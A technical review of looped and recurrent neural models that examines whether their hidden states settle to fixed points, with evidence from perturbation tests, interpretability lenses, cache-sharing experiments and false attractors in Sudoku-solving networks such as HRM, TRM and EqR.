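In *Beyond Depth Truncation*, Dau, Khuat and Nguyen (2026) tested Huginn, three versions of Sona (their own looped model) and two ordinary transformers. They added random noise partway through the computation, with a length equal to 10% of the state's, and measured the ratio of the disturbance's size at each step to its size at the step before. A ratio below 1 means the disturbance shrinks.

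| Model | Average ratio per step |
|---|---|
| Huginn | 0.892 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (ordinary transformer) | 1.011 |
| Sona, after 1,000 extra training steps with random depth | 1.053 |
| Qwen3-1.7B (ordinary transformer) | 1.060 |
| Sona, before the extra training | 1.067 |
| Sona, after 1,000 extra training steps with fixed depth | 1.069 |

Only Huginn shrank the disturbance. Each pass multiplied it by about 0.892, which would leave about 2.6% of it after 32 passes. A separate measurement supports this rate, since the relative length of Huginn's steps fell from 0.92 to 0.019 over 32 passes, a factor of about 0.88 per pass.

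The single ratio is a rough summary, though. Dau and colleagues also report that Qwen3 amplified disturbances more than 80-fold over its 28 layers, whereas steady growth of 6% per layer would amplify them only about fivefold.

Their conclusion that Huginn learned a contraction goes further than the test can show. A contraction can't have an orbit, so Huginn is not a contraction on any prompt that produces one. Random noise is also a weak test for unstable directions. Each token's vector in Huginn has 5,280 numbers, so typically only about 1.4% of the noise's length falls along any one direction. Growth along a single direction could therefore go unnoticed for many passes.

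The ratios above 1 don't prove that the other models lack attractors. A disturbance can grow at first even near an attractor, as in the matrix example from the first section, and Sona makes only eight updates. Sona also applies one block four times and then a second block four times, so it doesn't repeat a single map throughout. The two ordinary transformers don't repeat a map, so their ratios measure only how disturbances change as they pass through the layers.

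Of the released models, Huginn therefore has the broadest evidence of settling to a fixed point: its state settles, different starting states lead to similar paths, and disturbances shrink. Dau and colleagues didn't include the retrofitted Llama, Parcae or Ouro in the perturbation test. The retrofitted Llama and Parcae pass the settling test, and the only evidence that Ouro doesn't settle is its drift over 128 passes.

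### Whether random depth in training explains the difference

The three models that settle were all trained with a varying number of passes, and Ouro was not. Prairie and colleagues tested this directly by training Parcae-style models of four sizes, from 140 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with either a random or a fixed number of passes. Only the models trained with a random number showed convergence. They measured convergence by relative change, which can also shrink while the state keeps growing, but Parcae's limit on A makes unbounded growth unlikely.

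Their explanation is that training discourages the state from drifting, because the same closing layers must make good predictions from it after many different numbers of passes. A small experiment by Logan is consistent with this. A model trained with exactly four passes had a loss of 1.97 at four passes and 2.50 at 16, while a matching model trained with a random number of passes had a loss of about 1.88 at both.

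A looped model can predict well at many depths without reaching a fixed point. Huang and colleagues give the example of a state with one part that stays constant and another that changes sign on every pass. If the output depends only on the constant part, the loss is the same at every depth even though the state never settles.

Other experiments show that training with random depth is not sufficient to make a model settle. Every version of the small Parcae model was trained with random depth, yet the state of the version with ρ = 1 kept growing. In Sona, 1,000 training steps with random depth lowered the disturbance ratio only to 1.053, compared with 1.069 after the same number of steps with fixed depth. The Sona result is weaker evidence because the model had already trained for 40,000 steps, and the random depths never exceeded its usual eight applications.

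Random depth doesn't seem necessary either. Huang and colleagues applied their strict test to a matching small model trained with exactly five passes. It converged on 206 of the 304 passages, slightly more than the 191 for the model with random depth, but it took a median of about 153 passes instead of 114.

The two models differed much more in how close they were to their fixed points after five passes. Huang and colleagues replaced the settled states of the preceding text with those from pass five and measured how far this moved the endpoint of the next token. The median shift was 27% of the state's length in the fixed-depth model and 3.3% in the other. The fixed-depth model also predicted best at pass five and got worse with more passes. It had fixed points on many passages, but training had not made those states good for prediction.

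Backpropagating through only the last few passes during training can also make extra passes harmless, even without random depth. Huang and colleagues trained another model with five passes but backpropagated through only the last two. Running it for 64 passes raised its perplexity by at most 2%, compared with more than 25% when they backpropagated through all five. This is probably because truncated backpropagation trains each pass to improve whatever state it receives, while full backpropagation can train the five passes to work as a fixed sequence. Huginn and Parcae use both truncated backpropagation and random depth, so comparing them with Ouro can't separate the effects of the two methods.

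Random depth in training therefore seems mainly to affect how early the state gets close to a fixed point and how well the model predicts from there. The average depth doesn't directly determine how early this happens. Logan's models stopped improving at about their average number of training passes, four for one and eight for the other, but Dau and colleagues found that Huginn gained almost nothing after about 16 passes, even though its average was 32.

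Training Ouro with random depth would probably not be enough to make it settle to a fixed point. Ouro has no input injection, and its normalisation scheme was unstable in untrained models even when Blayney and colleagues added injection. Training Ouro's architecture with each of these features changed separately would show which of them causes the drift.

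## What a looped language model's settled state contains and whether the path to it matters

Once a looped language model has settled, further passes don't change its state. We can know this without knowing what the state contains or whether the model needed the passes that led to it. It helps to separate three claims: that the state stops changing, that the prediction stops changing, and that the state is interpretable.

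A settled state implies a settled prediction, because the model computes the prediction from the state, but the prediction can settle while the state keeps changing. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) ran the 2.6-billion-parameter version of Ouro on ordinary text. For 92% of tokens, the model's top choice for the next token was the same after the third loop as after the fourth and last. Yet the state of the 1.4-billion-parameter version keeps drifting when the loop runs for longer. How interpretable a state is also depends partly on the method used to read it.

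### The search for reasoning steps in Huginn

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, asked whether Huginn calculates internally in steps, reaching an intermediate result in its early passes and the answer later. They gave it arithmetic problems such as (9 + 8) × 2, told it to reply with only the answer, and read its state at the last token after every layer in each of 16 passes. They used both the logit lens and a "coda lens", which first runs the state through the model's two final layers.

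The two methods disagreed, and which one gave digits depended on the layer. After the last of the block's four layers, the logit lens gave unrelated words such as "friendships" and "impulse", while the coda lens gave digits. After the first layer, the logit lens gave mostly digits and the coda lens gave words such as "answer" and "clarification". This pattern repeated on every pass. A settled block has a different fixed point after each layer, so a method that works at one of these points can fail at another. The coda lens probably works best after the fourth layer because the closing layers receive only that layer's output during training.

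Lu and colleagues tested whether Huginn calculates in separate steps, using 67 arithmetic problems that it answered correctly and in which the intermediate result and the answer were different single digits. In 2 × 3 + 1, for example, the intermediate result is 6 and the answer is 7. If the model calculated in steps, the 6 should have risen in the ranking of likely tokens before the 7 did. Instead, both rose within the first few passes, and the answer generally ranked higher. In most examples their order reversed at around the sixth pass, which the researchers could not explain.

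This is fairly weak evidence against hidden steps. A pass has four layers, so both steps could happen within one pass. The model might also work out the intermediate result at an earlier token, where this test would miss it. The only comparison was with the word "the", but any digit might rank well in a sum, so a digit that plays no part in it would have been a better control.

Huginn's accuracy on GSM8K shows that the computation it does while settling is a poor substitute for writing out the steps. Without written reasoning, it got 3.11% of the questions right with 4 passes and 4.93% with 32, and going beyond 32 didn't help. With written reasoning, it got 24.87% under strict scoring and 38.13% under lenient scoring.

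### An answer that depends on the prompt at every pass

Wang and Reid used the Jacobian lens instead. They averaged the Jacobian between two points in the network over 1,000 passages of text. They then multiplied a state by this average matrix to estimate the state's typical effect at the later point, and used the model's output matrix to convert the result into token scores.

For the prompt "The capital city of the country famous for sushi is", "Tokyo" ranked first in Huginn from the second or third recurrence and stayed readable through all 16. Each lens worked only for the one or two recurrences before its later point, so the researchers needed a series of them. The answer probably becomes readable before the state has settled. In two small models of the Huginn type that Huang and colleagues trained, a typical token's steps stayed below 2% of the state's length only from pass 7 in one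 and pass 11 in the other. A stable answer can be wrong. When the researchers asked which currency the boot-shaped country used before 2002, Huginn answered "the euro", and Italy hardly appeared in the readings at any depth.

Huginn seems to rely on the prompt embedding, which it injects at every pass, to maintain its answer, rather than storing the answer in its state once it has found it. Wang and Reid tested this by changing the embedding partway through. When they removed it from recurrence 8 onwards, the answer's median rank fell from 11 to 2,749 within one recurrence, and then to about 40,000, which is no better than chance. When they replaced it with the embedding of a prompt that differed by one word, the model gave the new prompt's answer in all 30 trials. This worked even when they made the swap at recurrence 12 of 16. The old answer faded within about two recurrences, and the new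 one was near the top within about four.

The swap resembles the path-independence test. It used only three pairs of prompts and didn't measure distances between states, but it supports the view that Huginn's settled state is an attractor and that the path to it matters little.

It also shows that Huginn's attractor differs from a memory in a Hopfield network, which persists after the cue is gone. The prompt defines the map that Huginn iterates, so the attractor moves when the prompt changes and disappears when the prompt is removed.

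### How Ouro rebuilds its answers

Ouro has no input injection, and its training rewards a good prediction at the end of every loop. Wang and Reid followed the riddle "The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is" through Ouro's four loops. In the middle layers of the first loop, the lens gave "boots" and "footwear". In the second, third and fourth loops, it gave "Italy". But the average Jacobian from the middle of the second loop to the middle of the third did not carry "Italy" across. They conclude that the end of each loop destroys such content and the next loop derives it again.

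Without input injection, the third loop can use only what is in the state at the end of the second. The information must therefore survive in that state, either in a form that an average linear map misses or as clues from which the model can derive "Italy" again, so "destroys" is too strong.

Interventions on the model's state support the idea that later loops rebuild it after a change. Removing a single concept's direction from the state during the second loop left the answer correct in all 42 cases. Removing the ten directions that best described the state left it correct in only 6, so the later loops can repair a small deletion but usually not a large one. In another test, the researchers replaced one concept with another during the second loop. In the trials where this failed to change the final answer, the substitute answer reached a median rank of 7 at the end of that loop but fell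 to 44 by the fourth, while the original answer returned to first place.

Ouro can therefore undo some disturbances even though its state doesn't settle over many passes, so recovery of the answer alone is not evidence of a fixed point.

All these readings are limited because the Jacobian lens measures a state's effect on what comes later, so it cannot detect information that the model holds but isn't using for the current prediction.

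### Each pass repeats the stages of an ordinary transformer

Researchers often divide the layers of an ordinary transformer into stages. Early layers mix information between tokens, middle layers form a representation useful for many tasks, and late layers turn it into a prediction. Blayney and colleagues examined whether looped models spread these stages over all their passes or repeat them in each one. They measured mixing with a score that is 0 if every token attends to a single token and 1 if every token attends equally to all tokens so far. For the other stages, they tested how well simple classifiers and the logit lens could answer science questions from the state at each layer.

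The stages mostly repeated in every pass. One loop of Ouro had a mixing profile like that of a whole Llama model, although Ouro was trained as a looped model from the start. The retrofitted Llama kept the stages of the original Llama. Its opening and closing layers handled the first and last stages, and the loop repeated the middle ones. Parcae resembled a version of itself trained with a single pass. Huginn's mixing profile did not match that of any ordinary model, which the researchers attribute to its rescaling of the residual stream at every layer.

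In models that settle, some of this repetition is inevitable, since a layer that receives the same input on every pass does the same thing. But Ouro also repeats its stages within its four training loops, so repeated stages don't show that a model has a fixed point. When the models ran for more loops than in training, the stages drifted in Ouro and in the small Parcae-style model that carried its whole old state forward (ρ = 1), but stayed the same in the version with ρ = 0.25.

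In Huginn, the classifiers' accuracy rose for about the first ten passes and then levelled off. Blayney and colleagues leave open whether settling helps or restricts reasoning.

### Deleting the path from the cache

Readouts give only indirect evidence about whether the path matters. Huang and colleagues tested this more directly by using the attention cache to delete the path and measuring what the model lost.

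Each attention layer computes a key and a value for every token. The key determines how strongly later tokens attend to that token, and the value is the information they take from it. Language models store both in a cache to avoid recomputing them. A looped model normally stores a separate set for each pass, so a new token on its third pass reads the earlier tokens' third-pass keys and values. If only the endpoint of the loop matters, the model should work as well with only the keys and values from the final pass.

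Suppose that each pass changes a new token's state from h to h/2 + c, where c is the input from earlier tokens. As those tokens settle, c goes from 0 to 1.5 to 2.25 and continues towards 3. Starting from 0, h reaches about 4.9 after five passes. If c is 3 from the start, h reaches about 5.8. After 20 passes, both versions are within 0.001 of 6. Huang and colleagues prove that the two versions converge to the same state whenever the earlier tokens converge and the new token's update is a contraction.

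Their models make only five passes, too few for this convergence, so how much sharing one final set hurts performance depends on how close training has brought the states to their fixed points. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K questions that four 1.6-billion-parameter models answered correctly.

| Number of passes in training | Separate set for each pass | Final set only |
|---|---|---|
| Always 5 | 50.6 | 21.2 |
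| Random, mean 5 | 44.1 | 47.6 |
| Learned distribution, mean 5 | 47.2 | 36.5 |
| Learned distribution with a reward for variety, mean 5 | 50.3 | 47.9 |

The fixed-depth model, trained with full backpropagation, lost more than half its accuracy. Models trained at varied depths lost little or gained, and their changes of about three points are probably noise. Without a reward for variety, the learned distribution tends to concentrate on the depths that already work best. In a 400-million-parameter version, it chose five passes 67% of the time. A model trained this way is therefore nearly a fixed-depth model, which fits its intermediate loss of accuracy.

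The fixed-depth model probably does have fixed points, since a smaller version reached them on most test passages when it ran for long enough, but how well sharing works depends on whether the model is near its fixed point after the five passes it makes. In models trained with varied depths, sharing raised perplexity by up to 0.85% at five passes and by at most 0.11% at 16 or 32.

The fall in accuracy from 50.6 to 21.2 shows that this model depends on the keys and values from earlier passes, but it doesn't show that they contain information missing from the final set. With sharing, a token on its first pass uses keys and values from the fifth pass, a combination that never occurred in training. If a little further training with the shared cache restored the accuracy, the fall would more likely be due to this unfamiliar combination than to missing information.

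### Why truncated backpropagation favours fixed points

Near an attractor, the last few passes determine most of the gradient. Let J be the Jacobian of the update at the fixed point, and let B be the direct effect of a small weight change on one update. The weight change then moves the fixed point by

B + JB + J²B + J³B + …

The first term comes from the last pass, the second from the pass before it, and so on. Backpropagating through only the last b passes keeps the first b terms. If J is the single number 0.5, two passes capture 75% of the total and eight capture 99.6%.

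That explains why truncation does little harm once a model is near an attractor, but not why truncation would lead a model towards one. As the previous section discussed, the likely reason is that full backpropagation can train the passes as a fixed sequence, while truncation trains the last passes to improve whatever state they receive. Huang and colleagues argue that this favours states that further passes don't change.

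The tested models had 100 million parameters and always made five passes in training. Sharing the final cache raised perplexity by 21% or more in models trained with backpropagation through all five passes, but by only 1% to 3% in models trained with backpropagation through just the last two. Models trained with random depth and full backpropagation also tolerated sharing, so truncating backpropagation isn't necessary for that tolerance.

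Truncation did make the small models' predictions slightly worse at the five passes they were trained for, raising the loss by 0.07 to 0.10. The fully trained models had evidently learned to do something useful over successive passes, and truncation made the models more stable but lost that benefit.

Without input injection, perplexity at five passes was 1,046 after truncated backpropagation, compared with 40 after full backpropagation. The early passes of such a model must preserve the prompt for the later ones, and truncated training does not train them to do so.

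### Models that solve for a fixed point

Deep Equilibrium Models, which Bai, Kolter and Koltun introduced in 2019, define the output for an input x as a state z that satisfies z = f(z, x), regardless of the path to it. A root-finding algorithm can search for z without taking the same steps as the loop. Training uses the whole of the sum above, which equals (I − J)⁻¹B, where I is the identity matrix. Computing this requires only the endpoint, so training doesn't have to store earlier states.

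Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Solve the Loop*, developed this idea into what they call Attractor Models. A large ordinary transformer, the backbone, makes a first guess y₀ at the vector from which the model will predict the next token. A small module of one or two layers then refines the guess:

y_(t+1) = T(y_t, y₀).

The guess is both the starting point and an input to every step. A solver combines several recent steps to reach the fixed point faster, and stops when one more update would change the state by less than a small fraction of its length. For most of these models, training used only the first term of the sum for the gradient. In a small test model, this made each training step 2.7 times faster than with the full calculation and raised perplexity only from 33.91 to 34.05.

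An Attractor Model with 770 million parameters had a perplexity of 12.09, compared with 12.49 for Parcae and 13.08 for an ordinary transformer. When the solver was removed after training, predictions from the backbone's first guess alone were almost as good as those from the fixed point, and one refinement step was enough for the best results. The 140-million-parameter version without any refinement did at least as well as a Parcae model of the same size with eight passes. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad call this "equilibrium internalization", meaning that the backbone has learned to produce a guess close to the fixed point.

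They argue that the guess is close to the fixed point because a strong backbone is trained together with a weak refining module, but the loss applies only to the fixed point and doesn't require the guess to be near it. For example, the update y → y/2 − y₀/2, where y₀ is the guess, has its fixed point at −y₀. With this update, a backbone that produced the exact opposite of the right vector would give perfect predictions after refinement and terrible ones before it. The closeness of the guess is therefore an experimental finding that depends on the design of the module.

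Their explanation of why training stays stable has a similar gap. The factor (I − J)⁻¹ grows without limit as an eigenvalue of J approaches 1, and they argue that this keeps training away from unstable maps. But the two smaller language models were trained with the one-term gradient, which leaves that factor out.

The number of solver steps is also much weaker evidence for internalization than the tests without the solver. The number fell quickly during training and then stayed constant, but it had levelled off at a minimum of six or eight steps that the researchers had set in advance.

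### What iteration still contributes

Iteration contributes almost nothing when an Attractor Model makes predictions. It may still help during training if the fixed point gives the backbone a better target than it would otherwise have. The published comparisons don't show whether it does, because the models also differ in depth. The 770-million-parameter Attractor Model has 35 layers in its backbone and 2 in its refining module, while the transformer and Parcae models it is compared with have 18 layers of the same width. The backbone's first guess might be good more because of its depth than because of the fixed point. Training the same backbone without the refining module would show how much each contributes.

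Huang and colleagues tried a much smaller shortcut. They trained a two-layer network to predict the state their looped model reaches after five passes on a prompt, then applied the loop once to the predicted state. The looped model still made its usual five passes for each new token. In the 1.6-billion-parameter model, the shortcut lowered the average score on seven tasks from 60.0% to 55.5% and the GSM8K score from 47.9% to 32.9%. Stopping the loop after two passes on the prompt took about the same time and gave almost the same scores, 55.0% and 33.1%.

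The small network therefore recovered little of what the remaining passes provide, and it fell further behind the full loop in larger models. Some part of the model still has to perform the computation done in those passes. An Attractor Model can probably skip the loop because its backbone is deep enough to do most of this computation before refinement begins.

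## Correct and false fixed points in models that solve Sudoku

A Sudoku puzzle has exactly one solution, so researchers can check whether a model has settled on the right answer, which is rarely possible with ordinary text. Several small recurrent networks solve hard Sudokus by updating a latent state many times, but some of their runs end at stable states that decode to wrong solutions. *Flow Reasoning Models* (2026) calls these states spurious fixed points.

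### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model and its one-step gradient

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced HRM, a network with 27 million parameters that learns from about 1,000 puzzles. It has two transformer modules. The low-level module updates its state several times while the high-level state stays constant, and then the high-level module updates once. A few of these cycles make up a segment, and the model runs up to 16 segments on each puzzle. The low-level module receives the puzzle again at every update, and an output layer converts the high-level state into a completed grid. For most purposes, a segment can be treated as one update, z → F(z, x), where z is the model's state and x is the puzzle.

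Training updates the weights after every segment, using the error at that point, and does not backpropagate into earlier segments. Within a segment, it backpropagates through only the last update of each module. Wang and colleagues justify this with the sum B + JB + J²B + … from the previous section. Their "one-step gradient" keeps only the first term.

The sum describes how a fixed point moves when the weights change, so it applies only if the state at the end of a segment is a fixed point. The method also trains the model so that this state decodes to the solution. It therefore assumes that a solved state is a fixed point, which another segment would not change.

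In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) doubted that HRM reaches a fixed point when training applies the formula. In HRM's experiments, only four module updates come before the two that training backpropagates through. The published evidence of convergence used a longer schedule, and even then the residual of the high-level state stayed well above zero at every step. The low-level residual came closer to zero only after many cycles.

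Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) does not rely on this assumption. It uses a single two-layer network to update a latent state six times and then a proposed answer once, and training backpropagates through all seven updates. On Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard puzzles, TRM solved 87.4% of the test puzzles, compared with 56.5% when it was trained with the one-step gradient and 55.0% for HRM.

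The ablation shows that the one-step gradient hurts performance, but not that this happens because the model didn't reach a fixed point. Even at a true fixed point, keeping only the first term can be a poor approximation. For example, if J is the single number 0.9, the first term is a tenth of the sum.

### Solved puzzles that do not stay solved

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, tested the assumption directly. On Sudoku-Extreme it seemed to hold, since once HRM had reached the solution of a test puzzle, later segments did not change the answer. They then gave HRM puzzles with only one row or one cell left blank. It kept the right answer on only about 75% of these. In some cases it found the solution within two segments and then overwrote it, and in rarer cases it never solved a puzzle with a single blank cell. (HRM outputs the whole grid, so it can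 also change the digits that the puzzle supplies.)

Ren and Liu blame the training puzzles, which are all extremely hard. A segment seldom receives a nearly finished grid, so it is rarely trained to leave one unchanged. HRM's halting mechanism probably makes this worse. During training, the model stops working on a puzzle when a learned score indicates that it has likely solved it. Jolicoeur-Martineau notes that the average Sudoku gets fewer than two of its 16 possible segments, so few training steps can start from a solved state.

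To fix the failures on simple puzzles, they added an easier copy of each training puzzle, with a random share of the blanks filled in. The failures disappeared, and accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme rose from 55.0% to 59.9%.

Ren and Liu call the 75% result a violation of HRM's fundamental assumption, which is a little too strong. Each puzzle defines its own map, and an almost complete puzzle is an unfamiliar input to a model trained only on hard ones. The result shows that stability did not carry over to easier puzzles, but the solved states of hard puzzles, where training used the gradient, could still have been stable. Ren and Liu say that Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025) had already confirmed stability on Sudoku-Extreme in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*.

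### Plateaus, sudden solutions and wrong answers

Averaged over many puzzles, HRM's error falls smoothly from segment to segment. On a single puzzle, the error usually drops quickly at first, stays level for many segments and then, if the run succeeds, falls to zero almost at once. Averaging many sudden drops can produce a smooth curve. If every segment had a 10% chance of solving a puzzle outright, for example, the share of unsolved puzzles would fall to 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 and so on, although no puzzle was ever partly solved.

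Ren and Liu plotted the states along their two main directions of variation and sorted the runs into four modes:

- In a trivial success, HRM finds the solution within the first few segments.
- In a non-trivial success, the state lingers near one point for many segments, then jumps away and reaches the solution almost immediately.
- In a trivial failure, the state wanders or oscillates and the error stays high.
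- In a non-trivial failure, the state converges to a fixed point that decodes to a wrong answer.

For a puzzle of the second kind, HRM was started from many points on the plane through the wrong resting point and the correct one. States moved towards whichever was closer, with a clear border between the two regions. HRM reached the solution in one or two segments from the correct side, but from the other side it stayed near the wrong point for a long and variable time, sometimes for good. The wrong point attracts nearby states, but in runs that eventually leave it without outside disturbance, it can't be a true attractor and is more like a slow point or a region with a narrow way out.

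Ren and Liu suggest that false attractors are local minima of a count of rule conflicts. For each row, column and box, the count adds up the surplus copies of every digit, so a row with three 5s contributes 2. Between the false attractor and the true one, the count first rose slightly and then fell to zero. On this reading, HRM stays at a false attractor because every small change raises the count. They warn that it would be premature to say HRM minimises it. The evidence is thin, since a local minimum on a two-dimensional slice need not be one in the full space.

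*Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a TRM run that settled on a wrong grid. The grid had no repeated digit in any row, column or box, but it changed one of the digits the puzzle supplied. Its conflict count is zero, the lowest possible value, so it is a counterexample to the idea that false fixed points are shallow local minima of that count. A better measure would also penalise changes to the supplied digits.

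### Many attempts per puzzle

If some runs get trapped, varying the run should help. Ren and Liu found no consistent improvement from adding noise directly to HRM's state, so they varied the run indirectly in two ways. They relabeled the digits, for example by swapping all the 3s and 7s, which gives an equivalent puzzle that is a new input to HRM. They also ran ten versions of the network saved at different points in the second half of training. In both cases, they took a majority vote among the runs that halted. The table shows the percentage of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles solved.

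| Runs used | Original training | With easier puzzles added |
|---|---|---|
| One | 55.0 | 59.9 |
| Ten saved versions | 64.2 | 79.3 |
| Relabelled digits | 73.2 | 78.4 |
| Both | 85.4 | 96.9 |

The easier puzzles raise the accuracy of a single run by only 4.9 points, but they cut the error rate from 14.6% to 3.1% when both kinds of variation are used. Stability and variety seem to complement each other, because a vote works only if the runs that find the solution still have it when they halt.

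On Maze-Hard, where the task is to find a shortest path through a 30-by-30 grid, the same methods raised accuracy from 74.5% to 93.3%. False attractors were rarer than on Sudoku, and most failures came from states that kept changing. Some of these failures may be due to the data. *Equilibrium Reasoners* (Huang, Geng and Kolter, 2026) notes that most of these mazes have several shortest paths, while training and scoring accept only one. A model that moves between two valid paths would therefore look unstable.

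### Shaping the landscape of attractors

Huang, Geng and Kolter start from much the same picture as Ren and Liu, but treat the attractors as something that training can improve. Their Equilibrium Reasoner (EqR) is a TRM with two changes. Training starts each run from a random state instead of a fixed one, and it adds a little noise at every update:

z_(k+1) = z_k + 0.95 (f(z_k) − z_k) + 0.01 ε_k,

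where ε_k is random noise. Without the noise, this update has the same fixed points as f, because the step is zero exactly when f(z) = z. The random starts train the model on a wider range of states, and the noise discourages basins so small that a slight disturbance would push the state out.

A model can use more computation at test time in two ways. Depth scaling runs a single trajectory for more iterations, and breadth scaling restarts the model from many random states and picks one of the answers. Which of them helps depends on the attractors of the puzzle's map. Huang, Geng and Kolter distinguish four cases.

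| Attractors for the puzzle | More iterations | More restarts |
|---|---|---|
| None is correct | No help | No help |
| Correct and false ones coexist | Help only in the correct basin | Help most |
| A correct one with a small or weak basin | Help the state settle once it is inside | Help find the basin |
| A broad, stable correct one | Help | Seldom needed |

Suppose that 5% of random starts lie in the correct basin. Iterating from a start outside it never gives the right answer, but 128 random starts have a 99.9% chance of including at least one inside it. To select an answer from these runs, Huang, Geng and Kolter usually choose the run with the smallest residual over its last three iterations, because a majority vote will pick the wrong answer if most of the other runs end at the same false attractor.

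The next table gives their main results in percent. The mazes are new and each has a single shortest path, and the maze models are deliberately small. Training used at most 16 iterations.

| Model | Iterations × restarts | Sudoku | Mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-layer feedforward network | – | 2.6 | 0.0 |
| TRM | 16 × 1 | 84.8 | 44.9 |
| TRM with random starts | 16 × 1 | 86.0 | 68.6 |
| EqR | 16 × 1 | 86.4 | 82.2 |
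| EqR | 64 × 1 | 93.0 | 88.9 |
| EqR | 64 × 128 | 99.8 | 93.0 |

The two training changes nearly doubled accuracy on mazes but added only 1.6 points on Sudoku, so most of the rise from 2.6% to 99.8% on Sudoku has other causes. A 42-layer feedforward network solved 93.8% of its training puzzles but only 2.6% of new ones, so it had mostly memorised. Applying two layers 21 times, which is also 42 layer applications, raised the test score to 32.6%. Running this loop 16 times as long, with a weight update after every segment, raised it to 74.7%.

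Extra iterations also help TRMs that lack EqR's special training. Shi and colleagues solved 98.1% of the Sudokus by running ordinary TRMs for 6,400 steps and returning the answer with the highest halting score. Their own run of EqR solved 98.8%.

EqR's 99.8% may be slightly high. Huang, Geng and Kolter report 97.9% accuracy on a random sample of 2,048 of the same puzzles, with the same number of iterations and restarts. That is about 43 errors, compared with the four expected at 99.8%, and the gap is too large to be sampling error. The two figures may come from different rules for choosing the answer.

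EqR kept improving far beyond its training depth. Single runs on the sample solved 84.3% of puzzles after 16 iterations, 90.9% after 64, 94.6% after 256 and 96.1% after 1,024, which is about 43,000 successive layer applications. Easy puzzles need fewer iterations. With a learned halting score, the average run stopped after 59 iterations and accuracy was 0.8 points lower.

Huang, Geng and Kolter say that random starts encourage path independence, but breadth scaling only helps if the model is not fully path independent. Otherwise, all 128 restarts would give the same answer. The gain from 93.0% to 99.8% shows that for about 7% of the Sudokus, the outcome after 64 iterations still depends on the start.

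### Guessing or searching

Ren and Liu conclude that HRM is closer to guessing than to reasoning. It stays at the first fixed point it reaches, right or wrong, and most segments make no visible progress. Their further argument that extra attempts should matter less to a system that reasons is weak, because voting over several attempts also helps language models that write out their reasoning.

*Recursive Reasoning as Attractor Landscape Search* describes similar behaviour in TRM but calls it adaptive search. TRM produces a candidate answer early, and later steps mostly stabilise it. Runs diverge within the first few steps, and failed runs stay in stable states with high error. Adding noise to the initial answer and making several attempts brought an ordinary TRM close to the best results on Sudoku-Extreme.

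Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, disagree with both descriptions. They altered HRM's high-level state as it worked on Sudoku over 16 steps. Freezing the state from early on lowered the share of correct cells by 9.1 percentage points, and freezing it later lowered the share less. Setting the state to zero lowered the share by 6.8 points at the first step and 26.0 points at the last. Copying a later state into an earlier step slightly improved the result. They conclude that HRM gradually refines a solution while accounting for the rules.

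But these are averages over puzzles, and sudden solutions at different times would produce the same pattern, because the later the state is frozen, the more puzzles HRM has already solved. A better test would use only puzzles that are still unsolved and check whether HRM reaches the solution sooner from a state late in a plateau than from a fresh start. If it did, the plateau would contain hidden progress; otherwise, those segments would have been wasted.

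Shi and colleagues ran a similar test on runs that fail. They added noise to TRM's state at different steps and checked whether any of 16 attempts then solved the puzzle. The success rate fell sharply after only two steps. Restarting with noise solved many of the puzzles, but when a run was stuck at a false fixed point, none of their random disturbances to its final state led to a solution. So in failed runs, later states are worse starting points than the initial state, which fits Ren and Liu's description better than it fits gradual refinement.

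The chance of solving a puzzle is not the same at every iteration, though. EqR's unsolved share fell from 15.7% after 16 iterations to 9.1% after 64. If it had kept falling by the same proportion per iteration, it would have been about 1% after 256, but it was 5.4%. Either some puzzles are much harder to solve by guessing than others, or a growing share of the unsolved runs are trapped.

Neither "guessing" nor "search" fully describes how these models solve Sudoku. A run falls into a basin, which resembles guessing, but a blind guess would almost never complete a hard Sudoku, and one run of TRM solves more than 80% of them. Training has evidently made the correct basins large. "Search" suggests comparing candidates and rejecting bad ones, but a single trajectory does neither. A vote, a halting score or a residual selects among the answers only afterwards.

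### Whether a low residual indicates a correct answer

Huang, Geng and Kolter found that adding iterations and restarts lowered both the average residual and the error rate. This doesn't show that, for a given puzzle, the run with the lowest residual has the right answer.

They also work out when a low residual would guarantee correctness. Suppose that f is a contraction with factor L near a fixed point z*. Then

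‖z − z*‖ ≤ ‖f(z) − z‖ / (1 − L).

With L = 0.92, a state's distance from the fixed point z* is at most 12.5 times its residual. If z* decodes to the right answer with some margin over the alternatives, every state close enough to z* does too. But if z* is a false fixed point, the same inequality guarantees only that a state with a small residual is close to a wrong answer.

Shi and colleagues looked for false fixed points among 4,320 Sudokus that one TRM had failed to solve despite very long runs. In 239 cases the state had settled at a wrong answer, with a relative change per step below 0.0000025. In 4,073 cases it was still moving irregularly, and the other eight cases were periodic or unclear. Most of the failures were therefore not false fixed points, although many of the moving states stayed within one region and returned to it after a disturbance.

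The 239 false fixed points pass the usual tests for an attractor about as well as correct ones do:

- Their estimated spectral radius had a median of 0.9185. For 203 of the same puzzles, Shi and colleagues also found correct fixed points under the same map, and the median there was 0.9175. Many of the individual estimates had not fully converged, but they give no sign of a difference.
- After random disturbances as large as the state itself, all of them decoded to the same wrong answer 64 steps later.

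The states themselves often hadn't returned by then. After the largest disturbances, only 6.8% were back within the tolerance. Slow convergence could explain much of this, since a disturbance that shrinks to 0.92 of its size at each step is still at about 0.5% of its original size after 64 steps, far more than the test allowed.

A low residual can still be useful evidence if false fixed points are rare. The Sudoku-Extreme test set has about 423,000 puzzles. If the 4,320 failures come from the whole set, as seems likely, this TRM settled on a wrong answer for fewer than one puzzle in 1,700. Shi and colleagues also tested 450 other puzzles as a control, and 431 of them ended at correct fixed points. A settled state of this model is therefore very probably correct on Sudoku, but only because false fixed points are rare there.

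Whether a low residual indicates a correct solution depends on the model and the task. Huang, Geng and Kolter found that with an ordinary TRM, choosing the run with the lowest residual could do worse than a majority vote. This method matched or beat the vote only after the model was trained with random starts and noise. They describe the residual as a learned proxy, "not as a task-agnostic certificate".

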